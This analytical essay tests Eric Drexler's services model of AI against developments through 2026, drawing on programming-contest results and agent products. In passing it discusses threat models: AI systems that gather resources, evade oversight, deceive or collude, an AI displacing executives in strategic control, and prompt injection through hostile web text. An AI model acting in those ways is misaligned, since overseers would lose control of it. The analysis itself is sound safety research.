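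Drexler has two possible replies. He gives disarming an opponent as an example of a service, so a would-be conqueror could also use the pool of services and would not especially need an AGI agent. This preserves the premise that services can supply whatever an agent can, but it makes the services more alarming. His other reply is that defensive services would already be in place, which would make an attempt at conquest much less attractive. Dai questioned whether the defensive services would come first. In a further comment, he wrote that many services that reduce risk seem to require high-level general reasoning, while many that increase it may need only narrow technical skill, so the dangerous ones are likely to arrive first. He thought any prediction about this needed very wide error bars.

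A more ordinary motive is money. A reader of Drexler's 2023 post objected that an agent would be enormously valuable if its owner could tell it to earn money by any means, with almost no supervision. On this view, CAIS offers the same functions to the productive economy, but not to an individual who simply wants a larger bank balance. The objection applies to AGI agents in a way that the buyer's example does not, because the owner wants an agent without bounds.

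One answer is that a sensible owner would want to limit the agent, since it could lose the owner's money or commit fraud that lands the owner in court. So the owner sets a budget, a list of permitted activities and a date for review, and each of these limits makes the agent more like a service. This answer works only to the extent that the owner bears the losses. If the victims are strangers who will never trace the harm, the owner is like the buyer who pays 500 dollars of a 2,000-dollar loss.

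Ngo describes how a company might gradually arrive at a unified agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The narrow systems then consolidate into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. Ngo's scenario is hard to reconcile with Drexler's forecast that senior people will keep their authority, since each step towards losing it benefits the company. When a reader objected that a human could stay on and check the advice at little cost, Ngo replied that the human would then be like a board of directors, and the AI would be the chief executive.

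### The agent inside the model

Drexler's best reply to most of these objections is in section 13.3, where the coordinating service behind the "seamless interface" behaves much as people imagine an aligned AGI agent would. In 13.5 he calls general, intelligent agent services "surely useful" and places them within the scope of CAIS. On this view, the buyer in the example has bought a coordinating service that needs less supervision, and Ngo's overseer is another such service. The pool of services can also supply a unified agent to customers who want one.

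This successfully defends "no compelling value", but it comes close to making the claim true by definition, and the forecast loses most of its content. If the unified agent counts as a service, the model fits a world in which every company buys one general agent as well as it fits a world of ten thousand narrow products, so the forecast is hard to test by looking at what sells. Ngo saw this difficulty in 2019. He worried that a fuzzy notion of AGI had been replaced by a fuzzy notion of "service", which made sense for the systems of the day but might not for much more powerful ones. He found CAIS most valuable as a research agenda rather than as a framework for prediction.

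Part of the forecast still holds, because a coordinating service need not rewrite itself or pursue open-ended goals as Drexler's AGI agent does. He can still be wrong if companies start selling or using such agents before bounded services mature. But this narrower forecast also needs the missing premise, and the money-earning agent is a case where someone gains privately by removing the bounds.

The reply also weakens the recommendation. In section 12.7, Drexler credits CAIS with advantages that come from its structure, which lets developers test each component separately, limit what information it receives and reuse parts that have proved reliable. A coordinator made of such parts would keep these advantages. One large opaque model that did all the coordinating and most of the work would still be a service by Drexler's definition as long as its tasks were bounded, but its developers would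 have no separate components to test.

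## What observations would count against each reading?

Read as a forecast, the services model is almost impossible to disprove if a unified agent counts as a service, because almost any product would then fit it. Even a company that replaced forty separate products with one general agent would only have changed its mix of services.

Drexler's picture of "task space" in section 39 shows the difficulty. Every task is a point on a map with a great many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Every service is a tile that covers part of the map, and more general services are larger tiles. The picture sets no limit on a tile's size, so one model that did everything would cover the map as completely as a million specialists would.

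### A version that can fail

Drexler makes several commitments that are narrower than his definition. In section 3.6 he calls it "safe to assert" that the architecture of complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic", this time without adding "or readily could". In 38.5 he expects diminishing returns from stretching one system's ability to generalise across all human knowledge, and finds it hard to imagine what such generalisation would mean. In 39.2 he writes that it would be surprising if any single network architecture were best for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. An architecture is the design of a network before training, so this expectation could fail even if companies trained a separate network for each job.

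Section 39.10 describes general systems as a way to handle tasks that no existing service covers. A broader system learns the new task, which takes extra data and computing the first time. Behind it, Drexler pictures still broader systems that do AI research and use even more resources. He thinks that matching tasks to services well would "blunt the urgency" of widening individual models.

Together, these passages forecast that the most capable AI will come mainly as distinct systems, which developers build and test for a bounded range of tasks through a process separate from the product. Very general systems will mostly fill gaps, and people will continue to choose the strategy. If one general model became the cheap first choice for most jobs, with specialized systems filling the gaps, that would contradict the forecast but still satisfy the definition of CAIS.

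### Six claims and their tests

The narrower version contains the four forecasts already drawn from the report's sentences, on specialisation, products, research and authority. The advice rests on feasibility and safety. The table gives a test for each. Section numbers refer to Drexler's report, with Roman numerals for its two introductory chapters, and "neutral" marks observations that both sides would expect.

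| Claim | Sections | Would support it | Would count against it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 3.6, 17.4, 38.5, 39 | Separately trained systems lead in their own fields, and widening one system brings shrinking gains | One general model matches or beats the specialists in most fields, and developers keep gaining by widening it | Specialists inside a single model; one chat window in front of many systems |
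| Products | I.6, II.5.7, 12.3 | The agents that people use most do one kind of job, stop at the end of it, and stay fixed between tested releases | Most customers hand very different jobs to one general agent, or buy agents that pursue goals without an end | Growing sales of anything with "agent" in its name |
| Research | 1, 10, 33.3 | Different tools take over different research tasks, while people describe the tasks and judge the results | One system runs the whole cycle, from choosing questions to building its own successor | Faster research; a growing share of code from machines |
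| Authority | 27.6, 27.7 | Leaders reject or change AI proposals on strategy, and keep the power to do so | Boards or governments willingly and routinely let AI systems settle strategy | AI control of fast tactical decisions; a right of approval that nobody uses |
| Feasibility | 4.5, 13.5 | In like-for-like trials, bounded services equal unified agents in quality, time and cost, including human effort | Services keep losing such trials after serious work on both designs | Market share; a company's switch to agents without any comparison |
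| Safety | 8, 11.6, 26.10 | Systems with bounded tasks and resources stay inside their limits, even when overstepping would help them finish | Such systems gather resources, evade oversight or deceive as often as systems with open-ended goals | Ordinary malfunctions; deliberate misuse; a clean record among systems too weak to do harm |

A company might sell a thousand products that all run on one foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. The products would differ only in their scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. Each product could have a single job with a definite end, as the products forecast says, but the shared model would count against specialisation. If that model could translate, design wings and write training code, every product built on it would also carry an AI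 developer's skills, which Drexler saw little reason to include.

Specialisation inside a model is harder to interpret. Drexler describes a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The small networks began as copies of one design and specialised during training. He reasonably takes this as evidence that AI systems learn to divide labour. But nobody chose those specialisms, and the advantages he claims for structured systems in section 12.7 depend on parts that developers can test separately and reuse elsewhere. A single general model can also divide its labour internally, so the observation doesn't help decide between the two views.

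The forecast that leaders will keep authority has a similar weakness. Since leaders may choose on instinct, and section 27.6 also allows strategies that leave great flexibility for emergencies, a chief executive who always approved the first suggestion on the list would still formally keep authority. How often leaders refuse or change proposals is more informative than whether they sign them. The forecast is also conditional, because Drexler expects leaders to keep control as long as they lack high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose as people would wish. If leaders handed over strategy after gaining that confidence on good evidence, he could say that the condition no longer held.

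The safety claim is hard to test because someone can always blame an accident on a reckless developer. Section 26.10 attributes the classic agent problems, apart from those that arise in bounded contexts, to "reckless choices in AI-system development". A fair test therefore has to define careful development beforehand. By the standard in section 8.4, a careful developer limits the task in space, time and scope, and penalizes the system for using resources and for unintended effects that matter to people. If a developer meets that standard and the system still gathers resources or escapes its controls, that would count strongly against the safety claim. An accident in a system with no penalty for side effects would be much weaker evidence. Not every malfunction counts, since Drexler expects perverse interactions among services to be "a routine occurrence" (6.9).

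Part of the safety claim is that optimisation strips out whatever a task does not need. Researchers can test this without waiting for an accident. Drexler writes in section 8.3 that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", just as a racing car cannot carry a load of passengers. If developers optimised a system heavily for one job and it kept its other abilities, or gained new ones, this mechanism would have failed. Bounded systems might still be safe for other reasons, such as tight permissions, but the advice would lose one of its main supports.

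### Why ignored advice can still be good

Read as advice, the proposal claims that if developers build bounded services, they will get the work done equally well and avoid certain risks. Companies' decisions to build something else tell us little about whether that claim is true. It would count against the claim if bounded services did the work less well than the alternatives or carried the same risks.

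The equivalent test for AI would compare services with unified agents, using the same underlying model where possible and putting comparable effort into both. The unified agents have to stand in for an AGI agent, which nobody can yet test. A consistent loss of efficiency or generality from using services would contradict Drexler's claim in section 13.5 that CAIS works "without sacrificing efficiency or generality".

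The advice could still hold if the feasibility claim failed. Suppose bounded services cost 5 per cent more than a unified agent but halved the number of serious accidents. The feasibility claim would be false as worded, but most people would still want developers to use the services, just as they accept the cost of brakes. However, safety would no longer be free, and the hope that companies would follow the advice voluntarily would be lost. Evidence against the safety claim would damage the advice more. If bounded services caused as much harm as agents, there would be no safety reason to prefer them, even if they were quick and cheap.

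Companies' behaviour provides some evidence, but only if they have tried services. If a firm built both designs, measured them and dropped the services because they were slow, it has made a small part of the comparison, and its reasons deserve attention. Even then, it may have counted only its own costs, like the buyer who saved 23 dollars on each task while everyone together lost 7.

Drexler's forecast about industry could prove wrong even if his advice was sound. Suppose that by 2026 every large company sold one general agent, and specialisation and products had both failed. A laboratory might then show that a set of bounded services did the same work at the same price with fewer accidents. The companies might have chosen the agent because one product is easier to advertise than forty, or because investors liked it.

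The forecast could also succeed while the advice fails. Industry might build only services because they were profitable, and those services might prove as dangerous in combination as any agent. Section 14.8 warns that coupled services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

### Which comes first

Drexler's forecast in section 29.3 bears on more than one row of the table. He claims that broad services at a superintelligent level will, or readily could, come before agents at that level. A clean test would need the dates when each arrived, but from 2024 to 2026 nobody had a comprehensive pool of superintelligent services or an AGI agent in his sense.

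Weaker systems still provide some evidence. Drexler argues in section 35 that simpler systems of a similar kind come before advanced ones, and that large successes and failures rarely come before small ones. Small aircraft, for example, crashed before large ones did. If the same holds for AI, today's limited services and agents are early forms of the strong ones, and the order in which they appear is a clue to what follows.

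Rohin Shah, however, also expected services to come first, though he thought a single agent would win in the end. If bounded services were well ahead of general agents in 2026, that would do little to favor Drexler's view over Shah's. If general agents were ahead, that would be stronger evidence against Drexler's view than the opposite result would be for it.

The Afterword is worded more broadly than section 29.3, so more observations would count against it. If a capable general agent went on sale before any superintelligent services existed, that would contradict the Afterword, read literally, but not section 29.3, which compares services and agents at the same level of ability.

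The two could also arrive together, if one general model both supplied most of the services and acted as the agent. That would be a problem for Drexler's security argument, which depends on a gap between their arrivals.

### What readers proposed in 2019

In 2019, soon after the report came out, somebody on the forum LessWrong asked for the boldest predictions of CAIS for the next ten years or less. The asker usefully defined these as predictions that were reasonably likely under CAIS but least likely under rival views, chiefly those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Predictions that all sides shared were less interesting to the asker, even if they sounded startling to outsiders. The asker also discouraged purely theoretical disputes, such as how far people can break up high-level tasks,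 unless somebody could say what evidence would settle them.

The most detailed answer concerned which kind of AI would arrive first. Richard Ngo had already written that he was broadly sympathetic to the empirical claim that services able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs would arrive significantly before any single superhuman AGI. He suggested this might happen if deep learning kept succeeding wherever there was plenty of data without learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, and still not understand the law as people do.

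To make the prediction measurable, a participant proposed listing difficult jobs such as lawyer, doctor, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a publicly available AI service let a specialist do it as well as before in under a quarter of the time, or let someone with little training do it in about the time a specialist used to need. The participant predicted that more than 75 per cent of the jobs would become automatable within 75 per cent of the time it took for a single superhuman AGI to arrive, but admitted that all three numbers were arbitrary.

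If such an AGI arrived in 2039, twenty years after the discussion, most of the listed jobs would have to pass by 2034. If it arrived in 2027, the deadline would have been 2025. Another participant asked why the test used a proportion instead of a number of years, since a lead of a few months would be much less striking. The reply was that a number of years would reveal more about when people expected AGI than about CAIS. That is reasonable, but with a proportion nobody can calculate the deadline until the AGI exists. Before then, observers can only count the jobs that have passed.

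Other answers looked at the direction of research. One participant suggested that if work on general-purpose systems stopped producing impressive progress and specialised applications became more profitable, money would soon move to laboratories that concentrated on applications, a shift that anyone could check. Another guessed that Drexler would see about a 15 per cent chance of AI research shifting away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade and that MIRI might say 25 per cent, though neither supplied these figures. The same participant thought MIRI would also give a higher chance to an "AI winter", if that meant shrinking returns on investment and not just a fall in spending.

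The difference between 15 and 25 per cent is modest, and the guess is more about the methods than about what people build with them, since developers could use deep learning and reinforcement learning to make ten thousand services or one unified agent.

### How far an observation should move us

The definition of "boldest" in the 2019 question contains the right rule for weighing evidence, which is to divide the probability of an observation if the forecast is true by its probability if a rival view is true. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the updated odds.

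Suppose, with invented probabilities throughout, that someone starts with even odds between Drexler's forecast and the rival view that unified agents will dominate. Many companies then start selling products called agents. The probability of this is 0.9 if the forecast is right, since people would want task-focused agents anyway, and 0.8 if the rival view is right. The odds become 9 to 8, so the probability of the forecast rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

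Next, the product people use most turns out to be one general agent, to which they hand every kind of work. This had a probability of 0.2 under the forecast and 0.6 under the rival view, so the odds on the forecast fall by two-thirds, from 1.125 to 0.375. The forecast now has a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 per cent.

If the most popular product had been a set of bounded tools, the second ratio would have been 0.8 to 0.4, and the probability of the forecast reading would have risen to about 69 per cent. The second observation was a good test because it could have gone either way. The guess about research methods is a weaker one. If the field stays with deep learning and reinforcement learning until 2029, the ratio is 85 to 75, which raises even odds to about 53 per cent. A shift away from those methods would lower even odds to 37.5 per cent.

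Multiplying the ratios assumes the observations are independent under each view. If five companies copy one successful agent, they provide little more than one observation, and counting them as five would shift the odds much too far.

By the same arithmetic, if companies ignore the advice, that is only weak evidence against it. Suppose they would build unified agents with probability 0.6 even if bounded services were just as good, because of fashion, ambition or savings at other people's expense, and with probability 0.7 if services were worse. Seeing companies build unified agents would then lower the probability of the feasibility claim only from 50 to about 46 per cent. If services would lose a fair trial with probability 0.1 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false, seeing them lose would lower it from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

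## Did AI develop as many specialised systems or as a few general models?

Specialisation is the easiest of the four forecasts to check, because developers announce what they train and contests rank the results. Drexler wrote in section 38.5 of his report that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", which fairly described the field in 2018. Separate networks recognised faces, divided street scenes into objects and played Go.

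### Why specialists looked likely

Drexler reasoned mostly from how people and machines learn. One person can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, and neither needs much of the other's knowledge. He thought machine learning would follow the same pattern, with separate training for loosely connected bodies of knowledge (38.3). Attempts to transfer skills between tasks had also been disappointing, and in 17.4 he cites work from 2017 on how hard this was even among similar games. He then imagines one system that converses, guides vehicles and does AI research, and asks what its inputs and outputs would be and what objective would train it well on every task. He thought it "implausible" that reinforcement learning on a single system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He preferred a general system that could call on separate resources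 for each job.

Drexler adds an example in section 17.5 that turned out to favour general models. A driving system trained only on road data may not learn that children run after balls, because this is rare on roads and common in playgrounds. Drexler concluded that knowledge of human behaviour should be a separate component, which driving software and other systems could share. But if playground data improves driving, then broad training is valuable, and a developer can also get that breadth by training one model on everything.

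### How one model came to do many jobs

Text was, to a surprising extent, the answer to Drexler's question about inputs and outputs. A foundation model starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This is one task with one measure of success, but the network has to learn some chemistry, law and programming to predict the next line of a chemistry paper, a court ruling and a computer program.

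Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Many also add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. After that, adapting the model to a new job may need no further training. One company prompts the model to translate contracts and gives it a glossary. Another uses the same model, with a different prompt and tools, to answer customers' letters.

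Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI progress, argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had missed this. He took CAIS to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using only as much computing power as the task needed, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. Automation would then spread from tasks that needed little computing power to tasks that needed more. He thought this approach made sense with the small training budgets of 2018, but was very wasteful when training a model to perform adequately takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations.

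Barnett illustrated this with invented costs. Suppose that automating any one task costs 1 trillion dollars. Automating translation, box stacking and driving then costs 3 trillion, and companies work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. Now suppose that a general model costs 999 billion dollars and that adapting it to each task costs 1 billion. The first task still costs 1 trillion, but all three cost 1.002 trillion, and a hundred cost 1.099 trillion, against 100 trillion for a hundred separate systems. Companies would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, the kind of big "lump" that Robin Hanson had thought unlikely. Barnett admitted that the speed was debatable, since models become general by degrees.

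Drexler had already used most of this arithmetic to argue for training self-driving cars centrally. Barnett's argument spreads the cost across tasks instead of cars, and it works only if learning carries over from one task to the next, which the evidence in 2017 gave Drexler reason to doubt. He still came fairly close when he suggested, in section 39.9, starting a new service by fine-tuning a network that already performs a similar task. He didn't foresee that a single model could be fine-tuned for almost any task.

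Barnett still expected some specialisation. Big general models are expensive to run, so he thought developers would fine-tune them and then compress them as far as each job allowed. A translation model could be compressed a good deal, while an AI chief executive might need all the breadth it could get. He also credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems rather than one that acts as a unit. But only a few firms could afford to train the best base models, and most important systems would descend from those few, so a flaw in one base model could spread throughout the economy.

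This common ancestry also matters for Drexler's advice. Section 20 relies on diverse systems that criticise one another's answers, and it lists similarity between systems, such as a shared history, as one of the conditions that make collusion easier. A critic and a proposer that began as the same model share most of their history. Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can make such models differ through training, fine-tuning and prompts. They plainly can to some extent, but it's much less clear that the models will differ in the faults that matter.

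### What Drexler kept and what he changed

In a retrospective that came out the same year, Drexler says that language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He concedes that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that a single general technology could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code.

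He keeps the services model as an account of how people use the technology. Developers still adapt foundation models to particular jobs, which he thinks makes them cheaper, better and more reliable at those jobs. He sums this up as "Generality facilitates specialization." He similarly defends the claim in section 38 that broad systems coordinate narrower ones. He grants that foundation models put diverse abilities into one system, but he thinks the growing number of tools around them and the growing variety of models in use fit the argument.

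In 2019 "specialised" described what developers trained, but in the retrospective it mostly describes the role they give a model after training. The new claim is more accurate but much harder to refute, because nearly every use of a general model gives it some role. The retrospective does contain one new forecast that could prove wrong, which is that the best systems for general use would very likely employ several models even for language tasks.

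### A test from programming contests

Competitive programming offers a fairly direct comparison of specialised and general models. Contests are scored automatically, and OpenAI entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, with a model it had specialised for it. IOI entrants attempt six problems worth 100 points each and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

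OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three systems. The first, o1, is a general model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, from o1 for the 2024 olympiad by adding reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-designed selection procedure. The third, o3, is a later general model with more reinforcement learning and no such procedure. OpenAI also rated all three on simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website.

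| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2724 | 395.64 |

In the hand-built selection procedure, engineers split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. They grouped the programs by how they behaved on test inputs that the model had also written, ranked the groups with a learned score, and submitted the best. With o3, they generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI found that o3 often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one, which did part of what the earlier procedure had done.

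Specialising o1 added 541 rating points, 134 from the extra training and 407 from the selection procedure. But o3 then scored another 510 points higher without that procedure, and it passed the olympiad's gold-medal threshold of about 360 points. The specialised o1 reached that threshold, with 362.14 points, only when OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 had more training. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest and later ran o3 on the same problems, using a version with more recent training data, though it checked that the problems had not leaked into that data. Nobody made a specialised version of o3, so the paper doesn't show how much specialising the stronger model would have added. It does show that the next general model made a specialist obsolete within months, which would matter to a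 company deciding where to spend its money.

OpenAI drew that lesson in 2025. For that year's olympiad it trained no custom model and entered an ensemble of general ones, which finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The strongest model in the ensemble had also just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At the world finals of the university programming contest ICPC that September, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that they did so with no model trained for the event and "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever".

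### The specialists return in 2026

A specialised model has the best olympiad score so far. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA adapted two of its general models to contest programming. The larger one ran during IOI 2026, before the problems were public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human contestant scored 498.27. NVIDIA ran the test without supervision from the organisers and used up to 760 high-end processors. Only the time, submissions and lack of internet access were the same for the model and the contestants.

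Their measurements on the previous year's problems are more useful for assessing Drexler's claims, because they compare many models on one attempt at a time. Specialisation raised the score of NVIDIA's small general model from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent of the points, the kind of gain Drexler expected from narrow training. The specialised small model beat the company's large general model, which scored 45.5 per cent and uses about 18 times as many parameters at any moment. Specialising the large model raised its score much less, to 50.7 per cent, though it also received less training.

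But an open general model, GLM-5.2, earned 66.0 per cent without NVIDIA's specialised training. NVIDIA then trained a better version of its large specialist on GLM-5.2's solutions, but the new version reached only 59.4 per cent. For the live contest, the team made the specialist faster, with some loss of quality, and added a procedure that generates hundreds of programs, submits ten, and uses the scores to guide another round. The team's IOI 2026 results include no run of GLM-5.2 with the same procedure, so the winning score doesn't show that the specialist was better than a general model would have been.

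Other results also attribute much of the gain to the scaffold. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model, by sampling many programs and selecting among them. *Solvita* (2026) places three models in an agent loop built for contests, and estimates that this raises their Codeforces ratings from between 2700 and 2850 to above 3000. Without such help, even a strong general model can score below the average contestant. GPT-5.5 did so on all but one of a few olympiad tasks in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), which gave it a single try at medium reasoning effort.

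These specialised systems differ from the ones Drexler described in 2019. NVIDIA started from general models and trained them on solutions from other general models, which very closely matches Barnett's picture. Specialisation remains as a last stage, and much of it happens in ordinary software that a developer can reuse with the next general model.

### Where separate models survive

OpenAI's commercial models went the same way as its contest entries. The company sold a separate line of coding models called Codex, the last of which, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* announces that the next model combines Codex's coding ability with the company's general advances in a "single frontier model". *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) offers one model for writing code, online research, data analysis, documents and operating other software. In April, Romain Huet of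 OpenAI confirmed that "there's no separate coding line anymore" (quoted in Willison 2026). The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*, indicates that OpenAI had dropped a separate coding model before, so a specialist may yet come back.

Small models are better evidence for Drexler's view. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA project, scored 439.28 points on the IOI 2025 problems with only 3 billion active parameters, just over the gold threshold of 438.3, though it needed up to 2,000 generations to get there. NVIDIA researchers had argued in a 2025 position paper that small specialised models should do much of the work inside agent systems. That paper is an argument rather than a measurement, and NVIDIA sells hardware and software for building such models. Still, the economics are plausible, because a system that fills in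 the same form a million times a day has little use for a general model's other abilities.

A router, which chooses which model answers each request, is close to what Drexler proposed in section 39. His criteria for matching a task to a service include the model's size and how quickly it has to respond. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Along with the contest ensembles, this supports his 2023 forecast that general systems would use several models. It is only weak evidence for the 2019 forecast, because the models differed in speed and cost rather than subject, and either could write a poem or debug a program.

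Mixture-of-experts models, which divide work among specialised parts as the 2017 translation network did, are now common. NVIDIA's large model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Drexler was right that the design would spread, but specialists inside a single model are not evidence for or against the forecast.

Drexler's forecast held up better outside text. Protein structure is the clearest case, since systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold learn from data about proteins and don't need to hold a conversation. Developers also still train separate models for speech and for making images, though general models have begun to handle both. Even here, his doubt that one architecture would suit very different tasks now looks mistaken. Developers use the transformer, introduced in 2017 for translating text, in nearly all large language models and in many systems for images, speech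 and proteins. It works well enough in all these areas, though nobody has shown that it's the best possible design for each.

Driving, which Drexler paired with conversation, is also still done by separate systems. The general models that write code and reports do not steer cars on public roads. AI research, the third job on his list, has not stayed separate, because the models that converse also write software for training other models. Drexler was right about reinforcement learning in the narrow sense that nobody got a general model by rewarding an untrained network for success at every task in turn. General models got their breadth from predicting text, and the reinforcement learning came later.

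### A general model can have a narrow job

The report tends to treat whether a system's training is specialised or general and whether its job is specialised or general as the same question, because in 2018 the two usually matched. They can differ, as the four combinations below illustrate.

| | Bounded job | Job without an end |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | A translation network that handles one sentence at a time | A trading program told to keep increasing a balance |
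| General model | A foundation model that translates contracts and does nothing else | A general agent told to earn money by any means |

Drexler separates breadth of knowledge from breadth of task in section 21, where his example translator has very broad knowledge and a narrow job. A foundation model prompted to translate contracts comes close to this, so the failure of narrow training doesn't count against his forecast of bounded products. Agent products built on general models may or may not be bounded, depending on what their sellers and users let them do.

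The forecast's failure changes what keeps a system within its job. A general model that translates contracts may well be able to plan a vehicle's route too, so its prompt, permissions and training have to keep it on the task. Drexler expected specialised systems to be safer partly because they would lack irrelevant skills, but most services that run on foundation models don't have this advantage. Compressing a model for one job might restore some of it. Ficek and colleagues tested their specialists only on programming, so their results don't show whether the models had lost their other skills.

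### The score for specialisation

The forecast was mostly wrong. In language, mathematics and programming, which cover a large part of what people now use AI for, general models match or beat specialised ones, and developers keep benefiting from making them broader. OpenAI tried specialised models for contests and for its coding products, then dropped them in 2025 and 2026 respectively.

Some evidence still supports Drexler. Separately trained systems lead in work on proteins and in driving, and narrow training brings large gains to small models. The evidence would favour him more if specialised models beat the best general models in several fields with the same scaffold and computing budget. NVIDIA's olympiad result comes closest to this, but its specialised model began as a general one.

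## Were the agent products of 2024 to 2026 bounded services or unified agents?

Drexler expected people to want "AI systems that plan and act in the world" (II.5.7), so an agent product counts against his forecast only if it has the features of the unified agent he thought nobody needed. In the same passage he asks researchers to better understand where combinations of agent and task become dangerous, so he did not claim to have worked that out himself.

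### Features that separate the two classes

The report contains most of what a reader needs to draw a line between services and unified agents. A service has a client, and according to section 3.2, a system that serves no outside client must be described by its own goals. A service is also limited in scope and time. Classifying a product therefore depends on who sets its goal, how broad its jobs are, and how long they last.

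Drexler discusses memory in sections 9.4 and 20.3. Computers store information in a physically separate place, so a builder can cleanly separate doing one task from learning that accumulates over many. Drexler favours systems that start each problem with no record of the last one, partly because it would be hard for them to collude. He also writes in section 2.4 that each released version of a system can be a "fixed, stable software object". For today's networks, the question is whether the weights, the numbers set in training, change while customers use the system.

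He has no heading for systems that begin work unasked, but he observes in section 6.4 that computers need not act in an open world, accumulate changes over time or pursue anything beyond the current task. A product that starts on its own and looks for something to do departs from this.

None of these features is decisive alone. A smoke alarm acts without being prompted and a bank's fraud filter stores information about its customers, but nobody would call either an AGI agent.

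### Four products

The start-up Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer. A user describes a programming job in a chat, and Devin plans the steps, then writes and tests the code on a virtual machine with a command line, an editor and a browser. The user can interrupt, and reviews the changed code at the end. Cognition advertised from the start that Devin would learn over time, and the product later began keeping notes about a customer's code to use in other jobs. Devin does one kind of work and starts when a client asks, which is close to what Drexler had in mind.

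Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It works in a programmer's terminal, reads and edits files, and by default asks before changing them. It reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and in 2026 Anthropic added notes that the model writes for its own later use. Claude Code is also named for a single trade, but a system that can handle files and run commands can do most office work. Users had it research holidays and make slide decks. Anthropic responded in January 2026 with Cowork, which offers much the same system to people who don't program.

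OpenAI built a general agent by merging two narrower ones. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a research preview of an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled on websites in its own browser. A separate product, deep research, read many sources and wrote reports. OpenAI combined the two in July. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Operator could not write detailed reports, deep research could not reach pages behind a login, and many Operator requests were better suited to deep research. The combined product could brief a user on the day's meetings, buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or turn an analysis of three competitors into slides.

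The user still sets each task. OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and the user has to watch critical steps such as sending an email. Users could schedule a finished task to recur, such as a report every Monday morning. The page for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the product's team, describes tasks lasting up to an hour. At launch OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory feature for the agent, because attackers might have used it to extract private data through hostile text on a web page.

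OpenClaw is a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who first released it under another name in November 2025. It became widely known early in 2026. It runs continuously on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and passes them to whichever company's model the user has chosen. It keeps its memory in ordinary text files: a diary for each day, a longer file of things worth keeping, and a description of the agent's character, which the standard template encourages the agent to revise. A timer called the heartbeat prompts the model, every half-hour by default, to read a checklist and act on anything that needs attention.

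| Feature | Devin (2024) | Claude Code (2025–26) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenClaw (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | User, job by job | User, job by job | User, job by job | User, partly through standing instructions |
| Width of the job | Software | Software by label, most computer work in practice | Research, websites, documents, purchases | Whatever the user's computer and accounts allow |
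| Length of the job | Ends with the code | Ends with the request | Up to about an hour | Each job ends, the agent keeps running |
| Memory between jobs | Notes on the customer's code | Standing instructions and the model's own notes | Off at launch | Diary, long-term file, self-description |
| Weights in use | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Starts unasked | No | Only on a schedule or trigger that the user sets | Only on a schedule that the user sets | Yes, on a timer |

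### Disputed cells

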